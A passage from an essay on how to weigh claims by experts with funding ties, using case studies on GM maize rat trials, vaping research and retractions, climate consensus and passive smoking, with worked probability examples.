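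Kessler relied on private records to find that the companies had committed fraud. A smoker in 1975 had none of those records, but could see that the companies were still repeating a claim that the best available review had rejected eleven years earlier, and that was enough reason to stop trusting them about health.

### Séralini's rats

People without an industry to defend also hold on to failed claims. In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published a study of NK603, a maize that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto had tested the maize on rats for 90 days, and Séralini's team fed it to rats for two years. They divided 100 males and 100 females into ten groups of ten for each sex. One control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Six groups ate a diet containing 11%, 22% or 33% GM maize, grown with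 or without Roundup, and three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup. The team reported that treated females died two to three times as often as the controls, and that treated rats of both sexes often had two to three times as many tumours as the controls.

Critics objected mainly to the size of the groups. Nature reported that international guidelines recommend at least 20 rats of each sex per group for a two-year toxicity study and at least 50 for a cancer study. The team had also used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop tumours without any treatment. If half of all such rats grew a tumour within two years whatever they ate, a group of ten would have about a 17% chance of including at least seven rats with tumours. With nine treated groups, the chance that at least one would reach seven would be about 82%. With 50 rats per group, the chance that at least one would reach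 the same proportion, 35 out of 50, would be only about 3%. The single control group could also mislead, since it would have a 17% chance of including three or fewer rats with tumours.

Séralini replied that he had used the same strain and a similar number of rats per group as Monsanto, and had not designed the study to look for cancer because earlier tests had given no sign of it. He told a parliamentary hearing that he would have liked groups of fifty but could not get public money for them, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2012). These are reasonable excuses for running a small study, but not for drawing large conclusions from it. He promoted the cancer results as his main finding, with a book and a film. He also gave advance copies only to journalists who agreed not to discuss the paper with other scientists before publication.

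The study cost €3.2 million, and some of its funders had a stake in the result. Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014), in *Republished study*, thanked CERES, an association representing more than 50 companies, along with a private foundation, the French research ministry and CRIIGEN, a group critical of how regulators assess GM crops. CRIIGEN's president was a co-author. Séralini told the hearing that the funders included the supermarket chain Auchan, which he said wanted more openness about food testing after the mad cow disease scandal. A supermarket that sells food without GM ingredients can also profit from customers' fear of them. The team nevertheless declared no competing interests and said they were independent of the companies that develop GM products. They seem to have thought that only money from those companies could create a conflict.

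The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) rejected Séralini's study in November 2012, and so did reviewers in six EU countries. According to EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*, the team had by then acknowledged that their groups were too small to support conclusions about cancer and death rates. The French agency Anses also found the conclusions poorly supported, though it agreed with Séralini that not enough was known about the long-term effects of GM crops.

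A year later the journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, told Séralini that he would retract the paper if the team did not withdraw it. In his letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013), Hayes reported no evidence of fraud but called the results "inconclusive". Séralini's team answered, "We maintain our conclusions." The journal retracted the paper, and another journal republished it in 2014, with an editor's note that republication did not imply any judgment of its content.

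Séralini blamed Monsanto, with some grounds. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) reported that court documents revealed Monsanto's role in the campaign for a retraction. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, reported that Hayes had been a paid consultant to Monsanto since August 2012 and had not disclosed it. Hayes told The New York Times that Monsanto had played no part in his decision. A cautious reader should give the retraction little weight. But EFSA and the national reviewers had made the same objections a year earlier, and anyone can check how much results from ten rats are likely to vary by chance.

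Inconclusive results do not show that a claim is false, so the European Union paid for a larger trial. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, fed NK603 to rats of a strain less prone to tumours for two years, with 50 of each sex per group in the cancer part of the study. They counted 22 mammary tumours in the control females, 25 in the females that ate the most unsprayed GM maize, and 19 in those that ate the most sprayed GM maize. More males died in the group that ate the most sprayed maize, which looked worrying, but Steinberg and colleagues attributed this to the rats' greater weight, since pituitary tumours, the most common cause of death, were about as frequent in the controls. Even Testbiotech, which is critical of GM crops, reported in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603*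 (2018) that the maize had triggered no clear signs of health effects, though it noted that the two studies were not fully comparable.

Seralini (2020), in *Update on long-term toxicity of agricultural GMOs tolerant to roundup*, rejected the new trial. He pointed to the male deaths, accused Steinberg of undeclared conflicts of interest, and objected that all the feed, including the controls', contained traces of glyphosate. The objection about the feed is fair, because the traces could have hidden an effect of Roundup. The trial also did not repeat his test of Roundup in drinking water. But he had also reported harm from unsprayed GM maize, and that harm did not reappear. He argued that pollutants in the feed could explain why many of Steinberg's rats, including controls, had tumours. His evidence was that far fewer of his own controls had them, but he had only ten controls of each sex.

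Séralini first made a common mistake among scientists by publishing a small study with surprising results. Listeners had a better reason to distrust him when he conceded that his groups were too small but kept linking breast tumours to Roundup for years afterwards.

### Vaping and heart attacks

In June 2019 Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz, the tobacco researcher who had criticised the 2009 tobacco law, published a study of vaping in the Journal of the American Heart Association. They used a government survey of more than 30,000 American adults. People who vaped every day had more than twice the odds of having had a heart attack, even after Bhatta and Glantz allowed for smoking. Glantz presented this as further evidence that e-cigarettes cause heart attacks.

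But many people take up vaping to quit smoking, and a heart attack is a good reason to quit. Someone who smoked for thirty years, had a heart attack at 50 and started vaping at 58 would have counted as a vaper who had had a heart attack. Brad Rodu, a professor at the University of Louisville, checked the dates in the survey and found that most of the 38 vapers who had had heart attacks had them before they began to vape, on average ten years before.

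Rodu's research was funded by tobacco companies, while Glantz and Bhatta had public grants. A listener who judged them by funding alone would have ignored Rodu, who had found the mistake.

The journal retracted the study in February 2020. Its editors explained that reviewers had asked before publication whether the heart attacks came before the vaping, and that they had not made sure Bhatta and Glantz addressed the question. The editors then asked for a new analysis using the dates, but Bhatta and Glantz could not get access to the restricted data in time, so the editors decided that the conclusion was unreliable. Glantz stood by the paper and accused the journal of giving in to pressure from e-cigarette interests. There may well have been pressure, but that has no bearing on whether the heart attacks came first. The retraction shows only that this study could not establish that vaping is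 dangerous for the heart, not that vaping is safe.

### The lung-injury outbreak of 2019

In the summer of 2019, American doctors began to see young people with severe lung damage who had recently vaped. By February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had counted 2,807 people who were hospitalized or died, including 68 deaths. In early September 2019 the CDC advised people to consider not using any e-cigarettes while it investigated. Later that month Massachusetts banned the sale of all vaping products for four months. Many news reports and campaigners blamed vaping in general, which most people took to mean nicotine e-cigarettes.

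There were already reasons to doubt this. Americans had been using nicotine e-cigarettes for more than a decade without such an outbreak, and Britain, with some three million vapers, had nothing similar. About 82% of the patients who told investigators what they had vaped mentioned products containing THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis. In December, researchers reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oil that dealers used to dilute cannabis liquid, in the lungs of 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people.

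In January 2020 the CDC dropped its general advice and focused its warning on THC products, especially those from informal sources. About 14% of patients said they had vaped only nicotine. Some may have been hiding illegal cannabis use, but the CDC did not rule out that other chemicals played a part.

The CDC did well on this test because it changed its advice within about four months as evidence came in. Its original advice was also sensible, because people were dying and nobody yet knew the cause. Campaigners who blamed nicotine e-cigarettes that September made an understandable mistake. Anyone who still cites the 68 deaths as evidence against nicotine e-cigarettes, without mentioning cannabis, has less excuse.

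### When errors add up

Everyone who says much about a difficult subject is sometimes wrong, so a single mistake is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that an unbiased researcher's mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt their cause, and that a biased researcher's mistakes help it 90% of the time. A mistake that helps the cause then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favor of bias. A listener who began with a 50% belief that the researcher was biased should raise it to 64% after one such mistake, and to 95% after five in a row if the mistakes were independent.

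Checking whether a speaker's mistakes all favour their cause only works if the listener has seen all of the mistakes. An opponent who collects only the ones that helped the speaker's cause will find five in almost any long career. The opponent should also apply the same method to their own side. In the GM dispute, that means counting both Séralini's rat study and Monsanto's ghostwritten review, and in the AI debate it means counting the failed claims of both warners and sceptics.

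A refusal to correct a mistake is often more informative than the mistake, because researchers who mainly want to win have more reason to resist correction than those who want to know the truth. It is a bad sign when a speaker responds to a specific objection only by questioning the critic's motives, then repeats the claim to an audience that hasn't heard the objection. Answering the criticism with new evidence, as Séralini tried in part to do, is not a refusal to correct.

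### Forecasts, values and vague claims

Nobody can refute a forecast before it is due. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so a critic who calls this false before September 2027 is making a rival forecast. Probabilities are even harder to check. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 will not be refuted if we survive, because he thought survival was more likely. We can judge someone who gives such estimates only by checking many of their forecasts that have come due, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's.

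Value judgments can outlast the facts people cite for them. Séralini thinks regulators should require two-year feeding trials before they approve a GM crop. His rat study is poor evidence for this, but someone could hold the same view because they think a new food should face a heavier burden of proof than an old one. A person can also accept that smoking kills and still believe adults should be free to smoke. People who change the subject from the facts to freedom or caution haven't been refuted, but they haven't defended their factual claim either.

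Speakers can also avoid the test by never making a definite claim. A 1972 Tobacco Institute memo described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A listener can't refute a doubt, but can ask the doubter what they think is true, how confident they are, and what they expect the next study to find.

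## Do experts without a stake agree?

Listeners who can't judge a claim themselves can ask whether qualified people who don't share the speaker's funding agree with it. Of the five tests, this independent-agreement test is the best at catching a funder who has picked convenient experts. But experts sometimes agree because they have all made the same mistake.

### When agreement counts

Suppose five toxicologists like the one in the earlier example, whose word has a likelihood ratio of 4, call a food additive safe. If each has run their own tests, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, and a listener who was 50% sure the additive was safe should become 99.9% sure. If four of them have only read the fifth one's report and repeated it, the combined ratio is still 4, and the listener should be 80% sure.

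A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If those five call the additive safe based on one report, and two other toxicologists who ran their own tests call it dangerous, the odds that it is safe are 4 × ¼ × ¼, or 1 to 4, so the listener should side with the two.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He adds that even a colleague who accepts the first expert's opinion only 40% of the time provides no evidence if she is as likely to accept it when it is false as when it is true. Her agreement is evidence if she would have been more likely to object had the first expert been wrong. She might have done her own experiment, or she might have examined the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. So scientists who learn of a result from a colleague can still add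 evidence by checking it.

Experts can also share an error without copying each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five toxicologists bought the same faulty test kit, which makes any additive look safe. If they all call the additive safe, the listener should be only about 80% sure, not 99.9%. Five separate mistakes, each with a 20% chance, would happen together about three times in ten thousand, so if all five are wrong, the kit is by far the most likely reason. More experts using the same kit would not raise the listener's confidence, but one more who agreed after using a different method would raise it to 94%.

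### Climate scientists and their grants

Critics of climate science often say that researchers exaggerate global warming because alarm brings in grants. Goldman takes this kind of worry seriously, writing that people in a field might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to improve their chances of funding, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. Counting the experts who agree would not help much, since they would all have the same motive.

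Several researchers have measured how far climate experts agree. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes reported on the abstracts of 928 scientific articles on global climate change. None disputed that humans were causing most of the recent warming, although a quarter took no position. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 Earth scientists, 82% of whom thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 75 agreed.

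The best-known figure, 97%, comes from a 2013 article by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts published from 1991 to 2011. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, about a third endorsed a human cause, and fewer than 1% rejected it. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Critics complained that this leaves out most of the articles, that Cook's team counted weak endorsements along with strong ones, and that the volunteers came from a website devoted to rebutting climate sceptics. The last complaint matters less because the team also asked scientists to rate their own articles and got almost the same percentage. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate articles published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of a human cause.

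These counts are good evidence against the claim that climate scientists are deeply divided. But they don't settle the charge about grants, because the specialists who agree most also depend most on climate funding. To test that charge, we have to look for agreement among people with different funders and methods.

Governments with different interests pay for climate research, and their scientists have reached similar conclusions. In 2005 the science academies of 11 countries, including Russia, China, India and the United States, jointly stated that human activity had probably caused most of the warming of recent decades. Russia exports oil and gas, and China and India relied heavily on coal. In the United States, President George W. Bush opposed mandatory limits on emissions. His White House asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in 2001, and the panel, which included the prominent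 sceptic Richard Lindzen, reported that greenhouse gases from human activity were warming the planet. Over the next two years Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil industry lobbyist, edited drafts of government climate reports to play up the uncertainty. If American climate scientists simply told their funders what they wanted to hear, their findings should have softened in those years, but they did not. Exxon's own scientists and the Berkeley team that took Koch money also found warming, though they had no obvious financial reason to do so.

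The measurements also come from sources that would not share the same errors. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, both known for thinking that other scientists exaggerate the danger of warming, keep a satellite record of temperatures in the lower atmosphere. In the 1990s it showed little or no warming, and sceptics often cited it. Other scientists then found that the satellites' orbits had drifted, which distorted the readings. The corrected record shows warming of about 0.15°C per decade since 1979, somewhat less than thermometers on the ground show. Satellites and weather balloons also show that the stratosphere, the layer above, has cooled, as expected from extra carbon dioxide, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed it.

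Some of the agreement about climate change predates the grants. Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued in 1938 that the world had warmed and that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was partly responsible.

This evidence establishes the cause of warming much better than it predicts how bad warming will get. Scientists' forecasting models often share code and assumptions, so agreement among thirty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent models would be. In 2021 the IPCC still gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the hope of grants does bias climate scientists, we should expect to see it in what they say about the worst outcomes, where the evidence constrains them less.

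### Are GM crop scientists company shills?

Opponents of GM crops say the scientists who call the crops safe are working for the seed companies. The most thorough answer is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). A committee of 20 examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. The committee also made a comparison that did not depend on company data. It looked at trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes and other diseases in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, and in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. It found no difference that would suggest harm from GM food. The comparison would have shown a large effect but could have missed a small one.

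The committee also reached conclusions that seed companies would not have chosen. It found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster than before, and it described weeds that had become resistant to weedkiller as a major problem for farmers.

Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, reported that six of the 20 committee members who wrote the National Academies' 2016 report on GM crops had financial ties to the industry, such as patents or research funding, and that the report disclosed none of them. In a letter that appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report 'tainted'*, the committee denied that conflicts had tainted its work. Even if it was right, disclosing the ties would have been better, and a careful reader can give its conclusions somewhat less weight and look for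 the same finding elsewhere.

In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research on GM crops that it had funded, involving more than 500 research groups. It concluded that the crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Many European governments opposed growing them, so the researchers had little reason to expect a favourable answer to please all their funders. The trial that failed to reproduce Séralini's results on GM maize also had EU funding.

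Counting how many scientists agree is less useful. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 88% of members of a large American scientific association said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Hardly any of the 88% can have been paid by Monsanto. But most of them were not experts on GM food and had probably relied on the same few reviews, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the reviews themselves.

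The accusers are right that there is a funding effect in research on GM crops. In 2011 Johan Diels and colleagues examined 94 studies of the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. Studies with an author employed by the industry were much more likely to reach favourable conclusions, a difference too large to put down to chance. Industry funding on its own made no detectable difference, but many of the articles did not say who had paid for them, which may have hidden an effect. In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues looked at 672 articles on crops engineered to kill insects. They found that 40% of the articles had ties to the seed companies, and that those articles were 50% more likely to report results that suited the companies.

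Guillemaud's articles were about how well the crops kill pests and how soon pests become resistant, not whether the food is safe. They give farmers good reason to discount a company's promises about its seed. On health, a listener can set aside the studies with industry ties and see whether the conclusion still holds, as Lundh's working group recommends for medical trials. Without those studies, the evidence still supports the conclusion that the crops now on sale are safe to eat.

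### "95% less harmful"

Experts are much more divided over vaping, and the most famous number in the dispute came from a single meeting. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-day workshop in London in July 2013, at which a panel compared 12 nicotine products, from cigarettes to patches. The panel scored each product on 14 kinds of harm, seven to users and seven to other people, with 100 for the worst product and zero meaning no harm. It then weighted the harms by importance and averaged the scores. Cigarettes scored 99.6 and e-cigarettes about 4.

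In August 2015 Public Health England, a government agency, announced that e-cigarettes were "around 95% less harmful than tobacco". Its reviewers, Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek, had relied on this workshop and on a briefing for a parliamentary group. The medical journal The Lancet objected in an editorial, which the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance reprinted in *E-cigarettes*. The editors pointed out that Nutt's team had admitted they had little hard evidence about most of the harms and no formal criterion for recruiting the experts. They called this an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for the agency's main message.

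The editorial also brought up the funding, which came from EuroSwiss Health and Lega Italiana Anti Fumo, an Italian anti-smoking group. Riccardo Polosa, a panel member, was the Italian group's chief scientific adviser and had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. Another panel member had consulted for makers of stop-smoking products, which compete with e-cigarettes, so that tie could have created a bias against e-cigarettes.

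Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*, replied that EuroSwiss Health had told them it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and that neither funder had influenced the scoring. Panel members had challenged each other's scores in person, and the results hardly changed when they varied the scores and weights, so they thought no single member could have skewed the result. This is a fair answer to the charge against Polosa, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias if most of the panel began with the same outlook, and changing the weights can't reveal a mistake that everybody made.

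They also argued that millions of people had used e-cigarettes since 2006 without much sign of serious harm. That is good evidence against harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about lung cancer, which usually takes decades to develop. If people had only started smoking cigarettes in 2006, doctors would not have seen much of the resulting cancer by 2016 either.

According to VCU's *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*, Thomas Eissenberg and colleagues called the 95% estimate a "factoid" in 2020, partly because devices and liquids had changed since 2013. A tobacco-control blog at UCSF (2020) complained that even Eissenberg's group had not mentioned the industry ties of the panel behind the estimate. Another estimate, based on chemical traces in users' bodies, put the harm of vaping at up to a third that of smoking, which the researchers considered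 a likely upper limit.

Most experts agree that vaping is less harmful than smoking. The US National Academies concluded that it is probably far less harmful, while warning that nobody yet knows the long-term effects. But the claim that it is 95% less harmful comes from one panel, though many officials and journalists have repeated it.

### Does vaping help smokers quit?

The evidence on quitting smoking is better because researchers can run trials. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults, up to January 2026. Out of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 might succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 who use nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. The reviewers are confident of this difference, based on 11 studies, but less sure how e-cigarettes compare with counselling or no help. They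 found no clear sign of serious harm, though few studies followed people for long.

Industry money does not explain the finding that e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement does. The 2025 version of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* identified industry support in 16 of the 97 studies that gave funding details. Only one of the nine trials that compared e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement had industry support. With that trial included, people using e-cigarettes were 1.55 times as likely to quit, and without it they were 1.60 times as likely. The review's own funding came from Cancer Research UK and, for some of the newer work, from American government agencies.

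The Cochrane review is limited by what its trials compared. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the review did not show vaping to be better than the best use of nicotine replacement, which combines a patch, a faster-acting product and behavioural support (*Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, 2026).

The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a very different position. In December 2023 it said that nobody had shown that e-cigarettes sold as consumer products help people quit smoking across a whole population, and that the evidence of harm was alarming. It urged governments to ban all flavours, and said that any country using e-cigarettes to help smokers quit should control them like medicines.

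The Cochrane reviewers and the WHO could both be right about their own questions. Trials give e-cigarettes to adults who already smoke, but teenagers who have never smoked can often buy them in shops, and some smokers use them without giving up cigarettes. The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. In a Swiss trial of 1,246 smokers, published by Reto Auer and colleagues in 2024, people who received free e-cigarettes were more likely to give up cigarettes than people who received only counselling. But after six months, only 20% of the e-cigarette group had given up nicotine altogether, compared with 34% of the counselling group. Someone who wants to prevent cancer will probably call this a success, while someone who wants to end addiction may not.

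Both sides have rich backers. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation promoted switching to less harmful products, which Philip Morris also sells. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped to develop the WHO's tobacco treaty, but the WHO advised governments not to work with him. The foundation and the company parted in 2023, after a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

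On the other side, Bloomberg Philanthropies, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's charity, has spent more than $1 billion on tobacco control worldwide since 2007. In 2019 it announced a $160 million campaign against youth vaping, including efforts to ban flavoured e-cigarettes. It also pays for WHO reports on tobacco, and Bloomberg is a WHO ambassador. He doesn't sell anything that competes with e-cigarettes, so he doesn't have a conflict of interest like Philip Morris's. But a charity can also decide who gets heard by funding the groups that agree with it. A listener who discounts one network of grantees because it depends on a single funder should ask how much the other network depends on one too.

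Qualified people disagree even when everyone supported by either funder is excluded. In 2021 fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco wrote that the American debate had paid too little attention to the benefits of vaping for adult smokers. Many other tobacco researchers, including Eissenberg, think the enthusiasts underrate the risks. Experts agree that smokers who switch completely are probably better off and that e-cigarettes help some of them switch, but they don't yet agree on whether a ban on flavours would save lives.

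### How to check whether experts are independent

Besides the funder's name, a listener needs to know who funds the funder and what other ties the researchers have. Cochrane's 2025 review counted six studies funded by Lega Italiana Anti Fumo, an anti-smoking charity, among those with industry support, because of free devices from manufacturers or other ties.

Shared training is harder to spot. Goldman treats a degree or professional qualification as a kind of agreement, because teachers usually certify students who have mastered methods the teachers consider sound. If a method is flawed, all the students may learn it, as happened to the heart researchers who judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats. Agreement between people from different disciplines is better evidence. The case for global warming is strong partly because people who study ice, oceans, satellite data and the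 physics of gases trained in different departments.

A listener should also check whether two reviews use the same data. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, March 2026), an overview of earlier reviews, agreed with Cochrane about quitting. Eleven of its 14 authors also co-wrote the current Cochrane review. One of them is Hajek, who co-wrote the Public Health England report and led the two largest trials comparing e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement in the 2025 version of the Cochrane review. This overlap isn't improper, since a small field has few experts. According to CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026), Cochrane authors who had run trials took no part in decisions about including or grading their own. Still, a listener should count the trials and the teams that ran them, rather than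 treat the three publications as separate confirmations.

Finally, a listener should ask who chose the panel and whether a critic could have been on it. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which Nutt had founded, chose the experts who scored e-cigarettes. The American panel of 2001 was more convincing on global warming because it included Lindzen. Surveys, including those of AI researchers, have a similar problem because the people who reply may not think like those who don't. Doran and Zimmerman sent their questions to more than 10,000 Earth scientists, and about seven in ten didn't answer.

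## How do the tests perform on cases that remain hard to judge?

The five tests come from famous disputes whose outcomes we already know, so we should expect them to fit those disputes. Someone who looks for clues after learning the answer will notice the ones that pointed the right way and forget the others. To find out how often the tests mislead, we have to try them on people whose cases we did not use to create them.

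James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat are American epidemiologists who questioned the danger of passive smoking, and experts still disagree about part of what they said. Richard Doll, who helped to prove that smoking causes lung cancer, took undisclosed money from Monsanto while judging the risks of chemicals. Andrew Wakefield linked a vaccine to autism while lawyers suing vaccine makers were paying him. His claim is now known to be false, so we can use his case to check the results the tests would have given at the time. Each of these cases is well known because of a row about money, so we can learn little from them about the many funded speakers nobody has argued over.

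### A study that changed funders

In 1959 the American Cancer Society began a study of more than a million adults to measure the effects of smoking. Enstrom, at the University of California, Los Angeles, continued to follow the 118,094 California participants until 1998. He and Kabat selected 35,561 who had never smoked and whose spouse was also in the study. They compared those married to smokers with those married to people who had never smoked.

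In *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality in a prospective study*, Enstrom and Kabat (2003) reported relative risks, where the death rate in one group is divided by the rate in the other and 1 means no difference. The relative risk for lung cancer was 0.99 among women and 0.75 among men, and for heart disease it was 1.01 among women and 0.94 among men. They did not rule out a small effect, but thought it premature to conclude that passive smoking causes deaths from either disease.

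The Cancer Society paid for the study until 1972, and a Californian research programme funded by a cigarette tax supported it in the 1990s. When that programme refused to renew its grant, Enstrom turned to the Center for Indoor Air Research, which got most of its money from tobacco companies. The anti-smoking group Ash told The Independent that the two men appeared to be "deliberately downplaying the findings to suit their tobacco industry paymasters".

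That is a charge of deceit, and critics could apply the documents test quickly because lawsuits had already put the industry's files online. The article mentioned industry money only "in recent years", but the files show that Enstrom had asked for it in 1975 and began to receive it in 1992, while the tax-funded programme was still supporting him. SourceWatch's *James E. Enstrom*, a page on a campaigning website, quotes a 1997 letter in which he told Philip Morris that he needed substantial funding to "effectively compete against the large mountain of epidemiologic data and opinions". A campaigner might write this, but so might a sincere sceptic who needed a grant, so it is not an admission that he believed passive smoking was deadly.

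The files look worse for the funder. One industry reviewer warned that Enstrom's proposal failed to distinguish between breathing smoke and being married to a smoker. The same reviewer was impressed that two former Cancer Society epidemiologists would be consultants, because this "should add credibility" to the results. The industry paid for the study despite the warning. Judge Kessler included the study in her 2006 account of the companies' deception. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) replied that she had identified no specific error in the study and that he had never had a chance to answer the accusations in court.

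The prior-position test gives different results for the two men. In 1979 Enstrom had listed secondhand smoke among the possible reasons why lung cancer was rising in non-smokers, which annoyed the industry. He was raising doubts about the link by the mid-1990s, after he had begun working for the industry's lawyers. Kabat had doubted the link for longer. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health*, he recalls a 1985 article in which he and his colleagues saw no clear link with lung cancer, and says he was the only member of a 15-person government panel in the early 1990s to stress the weaknesses of the evidence. He took no money directly from the industry until 2002, though Philip Morris had funded the foundation where he worked in the 1980s.

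The against-interest test provides little evidence here. Kabat describes more than 180 letters to the journal, most of them hostile, and complains that no fellow epidemiologist wrote in to vouch for the two men. This reaction did hurt them, but it came from people who already disagreed with the companies, and the result suited the companies very well. The article did confirm that smokers themselves die at much higher rates, but Philip Morris had acknowledged the medical consensus on that four years earlier.

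### Did anyone refute them?

The most serious criticism came from Michael Thun, the Cancer Society's head of epidemiology, in *Tobacco industry publishes disinformation* (2003). He called the study "fatally flawed" because almost everyone in the 1950s and 1960s breathed other people's smoke, at work if not at home. The researchers also had no record of whether spouses kept smoking between 1972 and 1999.

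Mistakes about who was exposed can hide a real risk. Suppose that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 30%, and that 38% of the comparison group breathe just as much smoke from other sources. The comparison group's average risk is then about 11% higher than it would be without smoke, so the measured relative risk falls from 1.3 to about 1.17. The 38% comes from Enstrom's own 1999 survey, in which 62% of the women in the comparison group said they had not been regularly exposed. Enstrom offered this as proof that Thun had exaggerated. Thun answered that the survey had reached only 2% of the people in the original study. Enstrom and Kabat accepted that such mistakes could largely hide a 30% increase among men, but not among women.

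For lung cancer, though, their study was too small to contradict other research. The confidence interval for women ran from 0.72 to 1.37, which is consistent with both no effect and a 30% increase. Enstrom himself quotes a letter from experts at the World Health Organization's cancer agency, who found that adding his data to theirs reduced their pooled estimate only to 1.23. The heart disease results conflict more sharply with earlier reviews, which had put the increase at 25% to 30%. The interval for women was 0.94 to 1.08. *Effect of passive smoking on health* (Davey Smith, 2003), an editorial in the same issue, suggested that the two men might be overemphasising how negative their findings were. The study's figures for chronic lung disease were above 1 for both sexes, though not significantly.

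Twenty years later the size of the danger from passive smoking is still uncertain. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* (Flor, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) combined 104 studies of lung cancer and estimated a relative risk of 1.37, with an uncertainty interval of 1.30 to 1.45 if disagreement between the studies is ignored. Allowing for that disagreement widened the interval to 0.94 to 1.99, which includes no effect. The paper rated the evidence weak, at two stars out of five, but still concluded that passive smoking is harmful because it was associated with higher rates of all nine diseases examined. For heart disease, on which Enstrom and Kabat had departed furthest from other researchers, the estimate was 1.26, and its interval of 1.05 to 1.52 stayed above 1 even after allowing for the disagreement.

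The result of the independent-agreement test depends on the claim. Few experts without tobacco money share the view that it was premature to say passive smoking kills, but more of them share the doubts about how many people it kills. The Cancer Society's own 1981 analysis of the nationwide study found "very little, if any" extra lung cancer among smokers' wives. Enstrom also quotes Richard Peto, an Oxford epidemiologist who worked closely with Doll: "Passive smoking must kill some people, but the big question is how many."

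The Cancer Society could have helped settle the matter by running the same analysis on all one million participants, whom it had followed until 1972. Enstrom sent Thun blank tables to fill in, but according to Kabat, Thun never responded.

Kabat wrote in Quillette in 2023 that an independent committee of scientists had awarded the industry's money, but the files show that the Center considered the proposal under a programme that industry executives controlled, and that a board of tobacco executives and lawyers voted to fund it. As with Folta's denial, this is a reason to trust him less about the funding, but not about the science.

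All this looks much more like selection than deceit. The industry sought out a qualified researcher with doubts, encouraged him to work with another, and paid for a study that its own reviewer thought weak.

### Doll and Monsanto

Doll's work on smoking went against some of the richest companies in the world. But he was also a paid consultant to Monsanto for more than twenty years, at $1,500 a day in the mid-1980s, and the public learned this only in 2006, the year after he died. Monsanto had helped to make Agent Orange, a weedkiller that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. In a 1985 letter that did not mention Monsanto, Doll told the judge who had led an Australian inquiry into Agent Orange that he saw no reason to think it caused cancer, and he played down the evidence against dioxin, which had contaminated it.

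An experiment published in 1978 had already shown that dioxin caused cancer in rats, and in 1997 the WHO's cancer agency classed the type found in Agent Orange as a human carcinogen. In a 1988 review that chemical companies paid for, Doll concluded that vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics, caused a type of liver cancer but probably no other cancers. The agency had also linked it to brain and lung cancer, but later decided that the evidence was good only for liver cancer. Doll was wrong about dioxin and mostly right about vinyl chloride, and he had industry funding both times.

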